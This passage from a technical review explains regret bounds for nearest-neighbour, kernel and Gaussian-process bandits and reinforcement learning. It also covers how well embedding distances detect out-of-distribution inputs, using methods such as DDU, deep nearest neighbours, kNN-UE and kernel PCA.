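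If we leave out the bias term, distance no longer affects the error bar. The error bar then always shrinks as $k$ grows, so the algorithm averages every trial of A it has. The table shows the result for the original dataset and for the altered one, where every other trial between 0 and 1 failed.

| | Trials of A used | Estimated success rate of A | Error bar (points) | Upper bound of A | Action taken |
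|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, with bias term | 4 | 100% | 50 | 150% | A |
| Original data, no bias term | 204 | 99% | 7 | 106% | A |
| Altered data, with bias term | 4 | 100% | 50 | 150% | A |
| Altered data, no bias term | 204 | 51% | 7 | 58% | B |

(A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but capping the bounds there would not change any of these choices.)

With the original data, the agent takes A with or without the bias term, but it corrects mistakes faster with it. Suppose the four successes were luck and A succeeds only half the time at input 2. If the context stays at 2 and half of the new trials fail, the agent with the bias term switches to B after nine more trials of A. Without the bias term, it needs 54, because the 198 successes between 0 and 1 dilute each new failure. At an average loss of 0.4 per trial, the agent loses about 22 units of reward without the bias term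 and about 4 with it.

Leaving out the bias term has a worse effect with the altered data. The failures between 0 and 1 lower A's upper bound to 58%, so the agent takes B. If A always succeeds at input 2, its true success rate is far above this bound, so the inequality $f_{a^*} \le U_{a^*}$ fails. The agent loses 10 points on average in every round and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. In the full algorithm, the noise term keeps growing with $\log t$, but with $\theta = 1$ the agent would choose A only after about 30 trillion rounds.

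### Contexts without a bounded range

The assumption about balls in Reeve and colleagues' theorem limits how thinly contexts can be spread. Normally distributed contexts violate it, because their density falls towards zero in the tails. *Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies contexts without this limit and describes their tails by a parameter $\beta$. The probability of a context where the density is at most $u$ must be at most a constant times $u^\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means heavier tails. In one dimension, the paper uses $\beta = 1$ for a normal distribution and 0.5 for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

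Their adaptive method also adds a noise term and a bias term to a local average. For each action, it uses the largest $k$ for which the bias is no greater than the noise:

$$L\rho_k \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{k}}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest context in which the agent took that action. The method averages many outcomes where contexts are dense, but few in the tails or for clearly inferior actions, whose samples stay sparse because the agent soon stops taking them.

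If the nearest sample of an action is farther away than $\sqrt{\ln T}/L$, no $k$ satisfies the condition, and the method gives the action an infinite upper bound. With 1,000 rounds and $L = 1$, the cutoff is a distance of 2.6. If the agent had only the four trials at 2 and the 200 between 0 and 1, action A would have a finite bound at input 3 and an infinite one at input 10. An infinite error bar gives no information about A's success rate, but the agent can still use it because it only compares upper bounds. At input 10, it would try A before any action with a finite bound, however badly A had performed elsewhere.

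The expected regret of this method is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$T^{\,1-\frac{(\alpha+1)\beta}{\alpha+(d+2)\beta}} + T^{\,1-\beta}$$

The last term comes from the roughly $T \times T^{-\beta}$ rounds whose contexts fall where the density is below $1/T$. In these rounds, the expected number of earlier contexts within a unit of distance is less than about one, so the agent can do little better than guess.

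The following table gives the rates for $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The fixed-$k$ method, which Zhao and colleagues also analyse, uses the same number of neighbours everywhere.

| | Density has a floor | Heavy tails ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $k$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Adaptive $k$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{0.6}$ |
| Lower limit for any method | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{0.6}$ |

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the adaptive method's regret after a million rounds would be 100 when the density has a floor and about 4,000 with heavy tails. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on these exponents for all problems of the same kind. Better error bars therefore cannot remove the regret caused by rare contexts. Even if the contexts stay within a bounded range, the guarantee weakens from $T^{1/3}$ to $T^{1/2}$ when their density can approach zero, because the assumption then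 holds with $\beta = 1$.

Varying the error bar with the context also affects the regret guarantee. Zhao and colleagues point out that Guan and Jiang's nearest-neighbour method gave an action the same error bar at every context. That earlier method's regret bound for $d = 1$ is $T^{2/3}$, even when the best two actions rarely have similar expected rewards.

Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on artificial bandits with two actions and 1,000 rounds, averaging each result over 100 runs. The contexts followed uniform, normal, Student's t and Cauchy distributions, in one and two dimensions. The adaptive method had clearly lower regret than the fixed-$k$ method and two algorithms that divide the context space into bins, even though the binning algorithms used the number of bins that was best in hindsight. The researchers then used 60,000 images of handwritten digits as contexts and the ten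 labels as actions, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. The adaptive method again did better than the fixed-$k$ method for every $k$ they tried. These experiments measured total regret, so they do not show separately how the agent performed on the rarest contexts.

### GP-UCB

A Gaussian process already supplies an error bar that combines noise and distance, so optimism needs only a multiple of its posterior standard deviation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved regret bounds for this rule, called GP-UCB. In their basic setting there is no context, and the agent chooses the input itself. In round $t$ it takes the $x$ that maximises

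$$\mu(x) + b_t\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and the multiplier $b_t$ grows slowly. One of their examples is finding the hottest place in a building by switching on as few temperature sensors as possible. Maximising $\mu$ alone tends to get stuck at a local peak. Maximising $\sigma$ alone learns about the whole function, including places where it is clearly low.

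We can repeat the round at input 2 with a separate Gaussian process for each action, using the earlier prior and noise level, a length-scale of 0.25, and $b_t = 2$. As before, A has an estimated success rate of 90% and a standard deviation of 22 points. B's estimate is also 90%, but its standard deviation is only 2.5 points. The upper bounds are therefore 135% for A and 95% for B. The agent takes A, and nearly all of the difference between the bounds comes from the error bars.

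For action A, the upper bound is about 110% at input 0.5, 135% at input 2, and 150% at input 3, where the process has returned to its prior. If the agent could also choose the input, GP-UCB would choose input 3 over input 2 because the lack of data at input 3 raises the upper bound. An agent that explores by optimism therefore seeks out-of-distribution inputs, which makes sense when a failure loses one unit of reward and the agent learns from it. When a failure could be irreversible, a pessimistic rule that uses the lower end of the error bar is safer.

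### Information gain

With a Gaussian process, an observation at one input also narrows the error bars at others, so counting trials per action no longer suffices to bound the regret. Srinivas and colleagues use the information gain instead, which measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the function. With noise variance $s^2$, the gain from $T$ observations is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + s^{-2}K\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{s^2}\right)$$

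In this sum, an observation adds more information if the posterior variance at its input was high beforehand. For action A at input 2, the first four observations add 0.8 units in total, while the next 396 would add only 2.2.

Let $\gamma_T$ be the largest gain that any $T$ inputs could give. The optimism argument limits the loss in each round to $2b_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. If the agent often took inputs with wide error bars, the terms of the sum would soon add up to more than $\gamma_T$, which is impossible. Combining the two limits bounds the regret, with high probability, by

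$$\sqrt{C_1\,T\,b_T^2\,\gamma_T}$$

where $C_1$ depends only on the noise level. The bound is useful if $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, and that depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_T$ grows as $d\log T$. For the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues obtained $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the regret is close to $\sqrt{T}$ even in several dimensions. The nearest-neighbour rates worsen much faster with dimension because a Lipschitz condition allows rougher functions. The better rate therefore holds only if the function is as smooth as the kernel implies, and a misspecified kernel can invalidate it.

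*Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* (Valko, Korda and colleagues, 2013) derives almost the same rule without a prior over functions. Its algorithm, KernelUCB, starts from a linear bandit, replaces the inputs with the features a kernel defines, and fits the rewards by regularised least squares. The error bar is proportional to the posterior standard deviation. If the regularisation constant equals the noise variance, KernelUCB becomes GP-UCB.

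*Efficient Kernel UCB for Contextual Bandits* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) includes contexts by defining the kernel on pairs of a context and an action. If the kernel treats actions A and B as partly similar, the 400 trials of B also narrow the error bar of A. Standard versions of these algorithms take computing time proportional to $T^3$. Zenati and colleagues reduce this to $Tm^2$ by summarising the data with $m$ representative points. They obtain the same regret guarantee if $m$ is about as large as the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. They also show that this dimension equals the information gain up to logarithmic factors.

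### Current regret bounds for GP-UCB

The regret bound for GP-UCB depends on what we assume about the true function. As *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) summarises, Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ for functions drawn at random from the prior, and a weaker bound of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed function whose norm is at most a constant $B$. Both bounds hold up to logarithmic factors.

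*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a tighter regret bound for GP-UCB on random functions. With the squared-exponential kernel, the bound falls from order $\sqrt{T\ln^{d+2}T}$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln^2 T}$, so the exponent of the logarithm no longer depends on the dimension $d$.

For fixed functions, the difference between $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ can be large. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 in three dimensions, the best current bounds on the information gain grow roughly as $T^{3/8}$, compared with $T^{12/17}$ in the original analysis. With the current bounds, $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ is roughly $T^{0.88}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ is roughly $T^{0.69}$. Other algorithms achieve the lower rate, but according to *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno,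 Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026), the known bounds for GP-UCB still do not. The paper cites a 2026 claim that unmodified GP-UCB is suboptimal under some conditions, and argues that an earlier proof of the opposite contains an error.

The difficulty is that GP-UCB chooses its inputs in response to earlier outcomes. If an action does badly by chance, the agent samples it less, so the bad luck stays in the average. The noise in the data is then no longer independent of where the data lie. If we fix the inputs beforehand, the error bar needs a multiplier of only

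$$B + \sqrt{2\ln(2M/\delta)}$$

for $M$ candidate inputs and a failure probability of $\delta$. For inputs chosen along the way, the known proofs need the wider multiplier from Fiedler and colleagues' bound, with $2\gamma_T$ in place of the logarithm of the determinant, so it keeps growing with the information gain. With little data the difference is small. For the 204 trials, where the wider multiplier was about 5.8, the narrower one is about 5.6 with $B = 1$ and 1,000 candidates.

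Valko and colleagues avoid the problem with a modified algorithm that sorts the rounds into groups, so that the rewards within each group are independent given the inputs. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension, but it requires a finite set of actions. Takeno and colleagues instead split each outcome $y$, which has normally distributed noise of variance $s^2$, into $y + \xi$ and $y - \xi$, where $\xi$ is a random number with the same variance. Each of the two values has twice the original noise variance, but they are independent of each other. The agent uses the $y + \xi$ values to choose inputs and reserves the $y - \xi$ values for error bars, so the narrower multiplier is valid for those error bars.

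With this change, GP-UCB finds a near-optimal input at close to the best possible rate. Takeno and colleagues obtain near-optimal regret over all rounds by combining it with a procedure that gradually eliminates poor inputs. The splitting requires normally distributed noise with a known variance, so it does not directly cover actions that either succeed or fail.

### When actions have delayed effects

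In a bandit, an action affects only the current reward. In reinforcement learning, it also affects the agent's next situation, or state, and so its later rewards. An agent may therefore have to pass through familiar, unrewarding states to reach an unfamiliar one. Suppose the agent can enter one of two rooms. It has earned an average of 0.6 in the first, with an error bar of 0.05, and 0.3 in the second, with an error bar of 0.5. The upper bounds are 0.65 and 0.8, so an optimistic agent should enter the second, less familiar room. To do so, it has to account for the error bars on the rewards inside each room when it chooses which to enter.

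Domingues and colleagues' algorithm, Kernel-UCBVI, does this for episodes of $H$ steps by working backwards from the last one. At step $j$, the upper bound for taking action $a$ in state $x$ is

$$\tilde Q_j(x,a) = \hat r_j(x,a) + \sum_i \tilde w_i\, V_{j+1}(x'_i) + \text{bonus}$$

The kernel smoother provides the estimated reward $\hat r_j$ and the weights $\tilde w_i$ of similar past situations, and $x'_i$ is the state that followed each of them. $V_{j+1}$ is the upper bound on the reward still to come, capped at the number of steps left because each step earns at most 1. After the last step no reward remains, so the bound of zero is exact. At each earlier step, if $V_{j+1}$ is a valid upper bound and the bonus covers the smoother's errors, then $\tilde Q_j$ is also a valid upper bound. Working backwards from the last step, the estimates are therefore optimistic at every step.

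Up to constants and logarithms, the bonus is

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{C}} + \frac{\beta H}{C} + L_1 h$$

Here $C$ again includes the constant $\beta$, and the terms cover noise, the effect of $\beta$ and smoothing bias, as they did for a single reward. The new factor $H$ appears because an agent that misjudges where an action leads may misjudge the reward of all the remaining steps.

The bias term changes as well, because $L_1$ has to limit how fast the best achievable total reward changes with the starting situation. If the immediate reward has Lipschitz constant $\lambda_r$, and each step can multiply the distance between two similar situations by up to $\lambda_p$, then

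$$L_1 = \lambda_r\left(1 + \lambda_p + \dots + \lambda_p^{H-1}\right)$$

With $\lambda_r = 0.1$ and ten steps, $L_1$ is 1 if distances stay the same and about 11 if they can grow by half at each step, so a trial at a nearby input is weaker evidence when distances can grow.

Over $K$ episodes, the regret of Kernel-UCBVI is at most of order $H^3K^{2d/(2d+1)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the states and actions together. No algorithm can guarantee better than $K^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ under the same assumptions. Both rates are $K^{2/3}$ when $d=1$, but they are $K^{0.91}$ and $K^{0.86}$ when $d=5$. The gap comes from estimating where actions lead, which adds a term to the regret. This term stays constant when there are finitely many states but grows here, because the best bandwidth shrinks as episodes accumulate. Algorithms that skip this estimate and learn the total reward directly achieve the better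 rate. Domingues and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm or their analysis causes the gap.

In their experiment, Kernel-UCBVI nevertheless collected more reward over 50,000 episodes than every such algorithm tested. The agent moved through two rooms separated by a wall, each with one small rewarding region, and the comparison methods divided the rooms into cells. A version of Kernel-UCBVI whose distance function treated the two rooms as identical learned even faster, because each visit to one room also raised the kernel count in the other. Domingues and colleagues caution that a fixed bandwidth may eventually lead to a worse strategy, because the smoothing bias never disappears.

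The posterior standard deviation can also serve as the bonus at each step of an episode in reinforcement learning. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses an algorithm that does this, with contextual bandits as the special case of one-step episodes. For longer episodes, the regret bound has an additional term for the number of distinct value functions the algorithm could produce. This is because the algorithm fits targets at each step that include $V_{j+1}$, which it computed from the same past data. The error bar therefore has to hold for every $V_{j+1}$ that could have arisen, not only for one fixed set of targets.

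In *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026) add known symmetries to this algorithm, much as the experiment with the two rooms did. They average the kernel over all transformations that leave the problem unchanged, so an observation in one situation counts equally in all its mirror images or rotations. With $|G|$ such transformations, their bound on the information gain falls by a factor of $|G|$. In experiments on a grid world and a placement problem, the agent learned faster with this kernel than with the ordinary one.

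## Do distances still show unfamiliarity in a neural network's features?

An error bar from a nearest-neighbour or kernel model is only as reliable as the distance it uses. A suitable distance is easy to find when the input is a single number, as in the 204 trials. Distances between raw images or texts are much less informative, so researchers usually apply these methods to a neural network's embeddings, as NUQ does. The error bar then also depends on which differences between inputs the network preserves.

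### Why measure distances between embeddings?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Shifting a photograph slightly can change most of them without changing what it shows, while photographs of two different animals on the same lawn may match in most of their pixels. Similarly, two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things. A network such as ResNet-50 reduces an image to 2,048 features, and training it to recognise objects tends to produce similar features for images of the same kind of object.

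In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that a kernel method was much worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar images when it used features close to the raw pixels. With features from four successive stages of a ResNet-50, the ROC-AUC was 68 for each of the first two stages, 81 for the third and 91 for the last.

Distances between embeddings show unfamiliarity only if inputs that differ in ways that affect the outcome stay apart in the embedding space. Training does not ensure this. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish the two, so it may not represent the wings that would set a bird apart.

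### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. In the example of the 204 trials, suppose a network replaces the input $x$ with the single feature $|x - 1.75|$. Inputs 0.5 and 3 are both 1.25 away from 1.75, so they get the same feature. Measured by this feature, the nearest trial to input 3 is 0.0025 away instead of 1, and the kernel count with bandwidth 0.1 is about 50 instead of practically zero. No method that uses only this feature can distinguish input 3 from the middle of the data.

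Nothing in the training data reveals the fold, because trials at different inputs still have different features. The bias term does not help either, because the distance it uses is now almost zero. If the action failed 90% of the time at input 3, the smoother would still predict a 1% failure rate with a narrow error bar.

### Features that preserve distances

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe a condition that would prevent feature collapse. For any two inputs, the distance between their features must stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

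$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(\phi(x_1), \phi(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The upper limit stops the embedding from changing too much when the input changes slightly, and the lower limit stops different inputs from having the same embedding. The folded feature satisfies the upper limit with $K_U = 1$, but it violates the lower limit for every positive $K_L$ because inputs 0.5 and 3 have the same feature value.

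The usual way to encourage both limits is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector, which limits how far $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the whole block multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, because $g$ can add or remove at most a fraction $c$ of the original distance.

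These limits weaken with depth. After ten blocks with $c = 0.5$, distances may have shrunk by a factor of 1,000 or grown by a factor of 58. The lower limit also cannot hold for every possible image, because no continuous function can map 150,528 numbers to 2,048 without giving some different inputs the same features. At best it holds for the kinds of images that occur in practice. The condition also refers to distances between the original inputs, and if those are pixel distances, a strict lower limit would preserve differences that do not matter, such as a slight shift of the photograph.

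### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method that tied with NUQ on CIFAR-100, trains a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits one Gaussian per class to the embeddings and uses the resulting density to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If an input's density is high, the entropy of the predicted label probabilities (how evenly they are spread) measures aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is low, Mukhoti and colleagues advise against trusting the label probabilities.

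This separation matters for ambiguous images. An earlier method, DUQ, measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 may lie between two centres and so seem unfamiliar, even if the training data contain many such digits.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The densities of the clothing and the digits overlapped in two networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation, as we would expect from feature collapse, but not in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The entropy of the label probabilities could not separate the clothing from the digits in any of the three networks.

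The table gives the ROC-AUC for larger image collections. For the ensembles, it shows the better of two uncertainty scores.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Network | DDU | Ensemble | Entropy from one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Wide-ResNet | 97.9 | 97.7 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 91.3 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | Wide-ResNet | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
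| ImageNet | Unknown classes (ImageNet-O) | ResNet-50 | 71.3 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| ImageNet | Unknown classes (ImageNet-O) | VGG-16 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 50.7 |

With residual networks, DDU matched or beat ensembles of three or five networks in most of these tests. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the feature density was barely better than chance and did worse than the ensemble. This supports the explanation that the shape of the feature space matters, but it does not show how much spectral normalisation contributes, since the networks differ in other ways too. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections may improve the results even without spectral normalisation.

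Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that feature collapse in a network's last hidden layer can even help detect unfamiliar images. If each familiar class shrinks to a tight cluster, an unfamiliar image that lands between the clusters is easier to notice, though one that lands inside a cluster may be missed.

### Deep nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) measured unfamiliarity by the distance to stored embeddings, without assuming that each class has a Gaussian shape. It reported that the plain distance between a standard classifier's embeddings worked poorly. The resulting method, as summarised in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), divides each embedding by its length, finds the distance from the new embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training set, and flags the input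 if that distance exceeds a threshold.

Dividing each embedding by its length matters because the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images often differ in length in ways that interfere with the comparison. In one test by Fang and colleagues, a Gaussian kernel had a ROC-AUC of 51 on the original features, about the same as guessing, and 88 after they rescaled every embedding to length 1.

The standard large test uses a network trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The unfamiliar images come from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass, then report the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. For a standard ResNet-50, Fang and colleagues list an average false positive rate of 54% and a ROC-AUC of 85 with the nearest-neighbour method, compared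 with 67% and 82 when the score is the classifier's highest label probability.

The distances depended heavily on how the network was trained. With supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of each class together and pushes different classes apart, the nearest-neighbour method's false positive rate fell to 38% and its ROC-AUC rose to 91. The results also varied widely between image collections. With standard training, 12% of the texture images passed as familiar, compared with 76% of the images from Places.

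### Adding the neighbours' labels

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, used neighbours to correct the confidence of text classifiers. Their method, kNN-UE, combines the distances to the neighbours with the neighbours' labels. A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. kNN-UE multiplies all the logits by one weight before this conversion:

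$$W = \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i/\tau} + \lambda\left(\frac{S}{k} + b\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour in the embedding, and $S$ is the number of neighbours whose label matches the classifier's prediction. The method fits the four constants $\alpha$, $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $b$ on held-out data. Suppose there are two labels and their logits differ by 4. With a weight of 1, the classifier gives the favoured label a probability of 98%. A weight of 0.5 reduces this to 88%, and a weight of 0.1 to 60%. Any positive weight leaves the predicted label unchanged.

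The label term lowers confidence where the neighbours disagree, which the distances alone would not show. For one movie review that the classifier got wrong, only 11 of the 32 neighbours had the predicted label, and kNN-UE reduced the confidence to 60%. But the label term does not depend on distance. As an input moves away from all the data, the first term goes to zero, and if all the neighbours have the predicted label, the weight levels off at $\lambda(1+b)$. Confidence can therefore stay high far from the data, for the same reason that it does with the neighbours' vote at input 3.

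In Hashimoto and colleagues' experiments, kNN-UE mainly improved calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For a classifier trained on movie reviews and tested on Yelp reviews, kNN-UE reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.7 percentage points to 1.5. With the distance term alone, the gap was 2.2 points.

They also trained a classifier on the MNLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on a different collection, SNLI. The gap fell from 9.8 points to 1.8. But the corrected confidence was barely better than the original at detecting which collection a sentence pair came from, with a ROC-AUC of 54 compared with 52. This failure may not matter in practice, because both collections pose the same task and there is little need to flag the new sentences if the classifier works almost as well on them.

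### Kernel principal component analysis

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary most. To score a new embedding, we remove its components in those directions and measure the size of what remains, called the reconstruction error. A familiar input should have a small error because the directions were chosen to describe inputs like it.

Fang and colleagues apply a kernel version of PCA, which can describe curved patterns. They first rescale each embedding to length 1 and then compare embeddings with a Gaussian kernel. In its textbook form, and leaving aside the step that centres the data, the squared reconstruction error is

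$$k(x,x) - \sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\big(\mathbf{u}_j^\top \mathbf{k}(x)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ are the $q$ largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $K$ and their eigenvectors. This is close to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. We get that variance by including all $n$ eigenvalues and replacing each $\lambda_j$ in the denominator with $\lambda_j + s^2$. The noise variance makes the Gaussian process give less weight to patterns with small eigenvalues, while kernel PCA leaves them out entirely.

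The full kernel matrix for 1.28 million training images would be far too large, so Fang and colleagues approximate it. Their best version compares each new image with only 2,048 training images. They choose the images with the lowest combined logits because these lie near the edge of the familiar region. These tend to be the images the classifier is least sure about. Choosing images at random instead raised the average false positive rate from 38% to 50%.

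The table compares this version with other methods on the four unfamiliar collections. Each cell gives the average false positive rate, followed by the ROC-AUC. NNGuide is another neighbour-based method, and the vision transformer is a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, contrastive training | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep nearest neighbours | 54% / 85 | 38% / 91 | 57% / 87 |
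| NNGuide | not reported | 27% / 93 | 37% / 91 |
| Kernel PCA | 38% / 91 | 20% / 95 | 42% / 89 |

Kernel PCA also took only about 0.2 milliseconds per image and 83 megabytes of storage, compared with 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes for a neighbour search. But its advantage depended on the network, and NNGuide did better on the vision transformer. Combining two versions of kernel PCA lowered the false positive rate there to 32%, but the ROC-AUC stayed at 89. The results also depended heavily on the kernel's width. If the kernel is too narrow, all images seem unrelated to each other, and if it is too wide, the method behaves like ordinary PCA, which had a ROC-AUC of only 57.

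### Which priors stay uncertain between clusters?

A network can also be too certain in a gap between groups of training examples. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that estimate their future reward and explore where the estimate is uncertain. The method adds a fixed random function, the prior, to a trainable network, and training makes the network cancel the prior at the observed inputs. This is repeated with several random priors, and the spread of the resulting sums measures epistemic uncertainty.

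The usual prior is a randomly initialised ReLU network, a neural network whose output consists of linear pieces. In a one-dimensional example, these random functions were almost straight lines. When the trainable network cancels a straight line at two clusters of data, it tends to cancel the line between them too, so the uncertainty disappears in the gap. An ordinary ensemble of networks also gave low uncertainty there, although its predictions were inaccurate.

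Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead build the prior from random cosine waves, which approximate a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. This prior keeps varying between the clusters, so cancelling it at the data does not cancel it in the gap.

The Gaussian processes for the 204 trials show the same difference. At input 1.5, halfway between the two groups of trials, the linear kernel gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It gives 15 points at input 2, even though there are four trials at 2 and none at 1.5. The squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.25 gives about 49 points at 1.5, almost the full prior uncertainty.

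Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets of real data. They sorted each dataset by one input variable, removed the middle third from training and treated it as unfamiliar. They also tested the priors on artificial functions drawn from a Gaussian process. The table shows how well each method detected unfamiliar inputs and how strongly its uncertainty correlated with the size of its prediction errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

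| Method | ROC-AUC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | ROC-AUC, artificial functions | Correlation with error, artificial functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 73 | 0.30 | 93 | 0.41 |
| ReLU priors | 75 | 0.18 | 99.5 | 0.39 |
| Cosine priors, length-scale 0.25 | 84 | 0.18 | 99.7 | 0.60 |
| Cosine priors, length-scale 0.5 | 80 | 0.19 | 99.7 | 0.68 |

On the eight datasets, the cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors more closely. This is probably because the priors and the networks that cancel them never use the outcomes in this experiment. Like a kernel count, they cannot show that the function is harder to predict in one familiar region than in another. The ensemble's members learn from the outcomes, so their disagreement can reflect such differences. On the artificial functions,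 the cosine priors did better on both measures, perhaps because their smoothness assumption was correct there.

The two measures also treat unfamiliar inputs differently. The ROC-AUC includes only those whose errors exceed the 90th percentile of errors on familiar inputs. A method's ROC-AUC therefore doesn't fall when the method is very uncertain about an unfamiliar input that it predicts well, but its correlation does. A weakness of the correlations is that the true functions behind the eight datasets are unknown, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured errors against a reference network trained on all the data.

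A reliable sign of unfamiliarity can still help an agent explore. In tests without rewards, the agent with cosine priors and several other improvements explored more of a maze and of a simulated running robot's range of movement than any method it was compared with. On a third task, it matched the best of them. But the researchers chose the length-scale separately for each task using preliminary runs, and the best value was 1 for the maze and 7.5 for the robot. They caution that their simple smoothness assumption may not suit images or learned features, where distances can again be misleading.

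### What detection benchmarks leave out

The regression and text results show that detection and error estimation can each improve without the other. In regression, on a dataset of power-plant measurements, switching from the ensemble to cosine priors with length-scale 0.25 raised the ROC-AUC from 56 to 91, but the correlation with the error stayed near zero. In text, kNN-UE made confidence far better calibrated, but detection remained close to chance. On a benchmark that scores only detection, the first change would look like a major advance and the second would make almost no difference, yet the second could be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust each prediction.

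The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, which ROC-AUC and the false positive rate don't reflect. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, kernel PCA with the contrastively trained ResNet-50 would flag about 80 of them at the standard threshold, along with 495 familiar images. About six out of seven flags would then be false alarms. The number flagged could differ from 80 if the unfamiliar images didn't resemble the benchmark's mixture, since the method missed 7% of the iNaturalist images but 30% of those from Places.

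A benchmark can instead test whether an uncertainty score helps with the task people want it for. Mukhoti and colleagues did this for active learning, in which a program picks the examples that a person should label next. The program had to pick from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when the program picked the images with the lowest feature density. Accuracy never rose above about 50% when it picked those with the highest entropy, because it kept picking ambiguous digits, from which the network could learn little.

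## When do the estimates understate failure in rarely sampled regions?

An error bar can be narrow at an input where the action often fails, and this risk is greatest where few trials took place. A small sample may contain no failures by luck, the model may rely on trials from safer inputs, or its assumptions about which inputs are similar may be wrong. Earlier outcomes may have influenced where later trials took place. Many guarantees limit only the average error, so they allow large errors in regions that account for few inputs.

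### Four trials without a failure

If an action fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Four trials all succeed 24% of the time if the failure rate is 30%, and 96% of the time if it is 1%. The four successes at input 2 are therefore only four times as likely at the lower rate, so they are weak evidence of safety.

To find which failure rates a clean record rules out at 95% confidence, we look for the highest rate at which that record would still have a probability of 5%:

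$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good for large $n$.

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.00002% | 5% |

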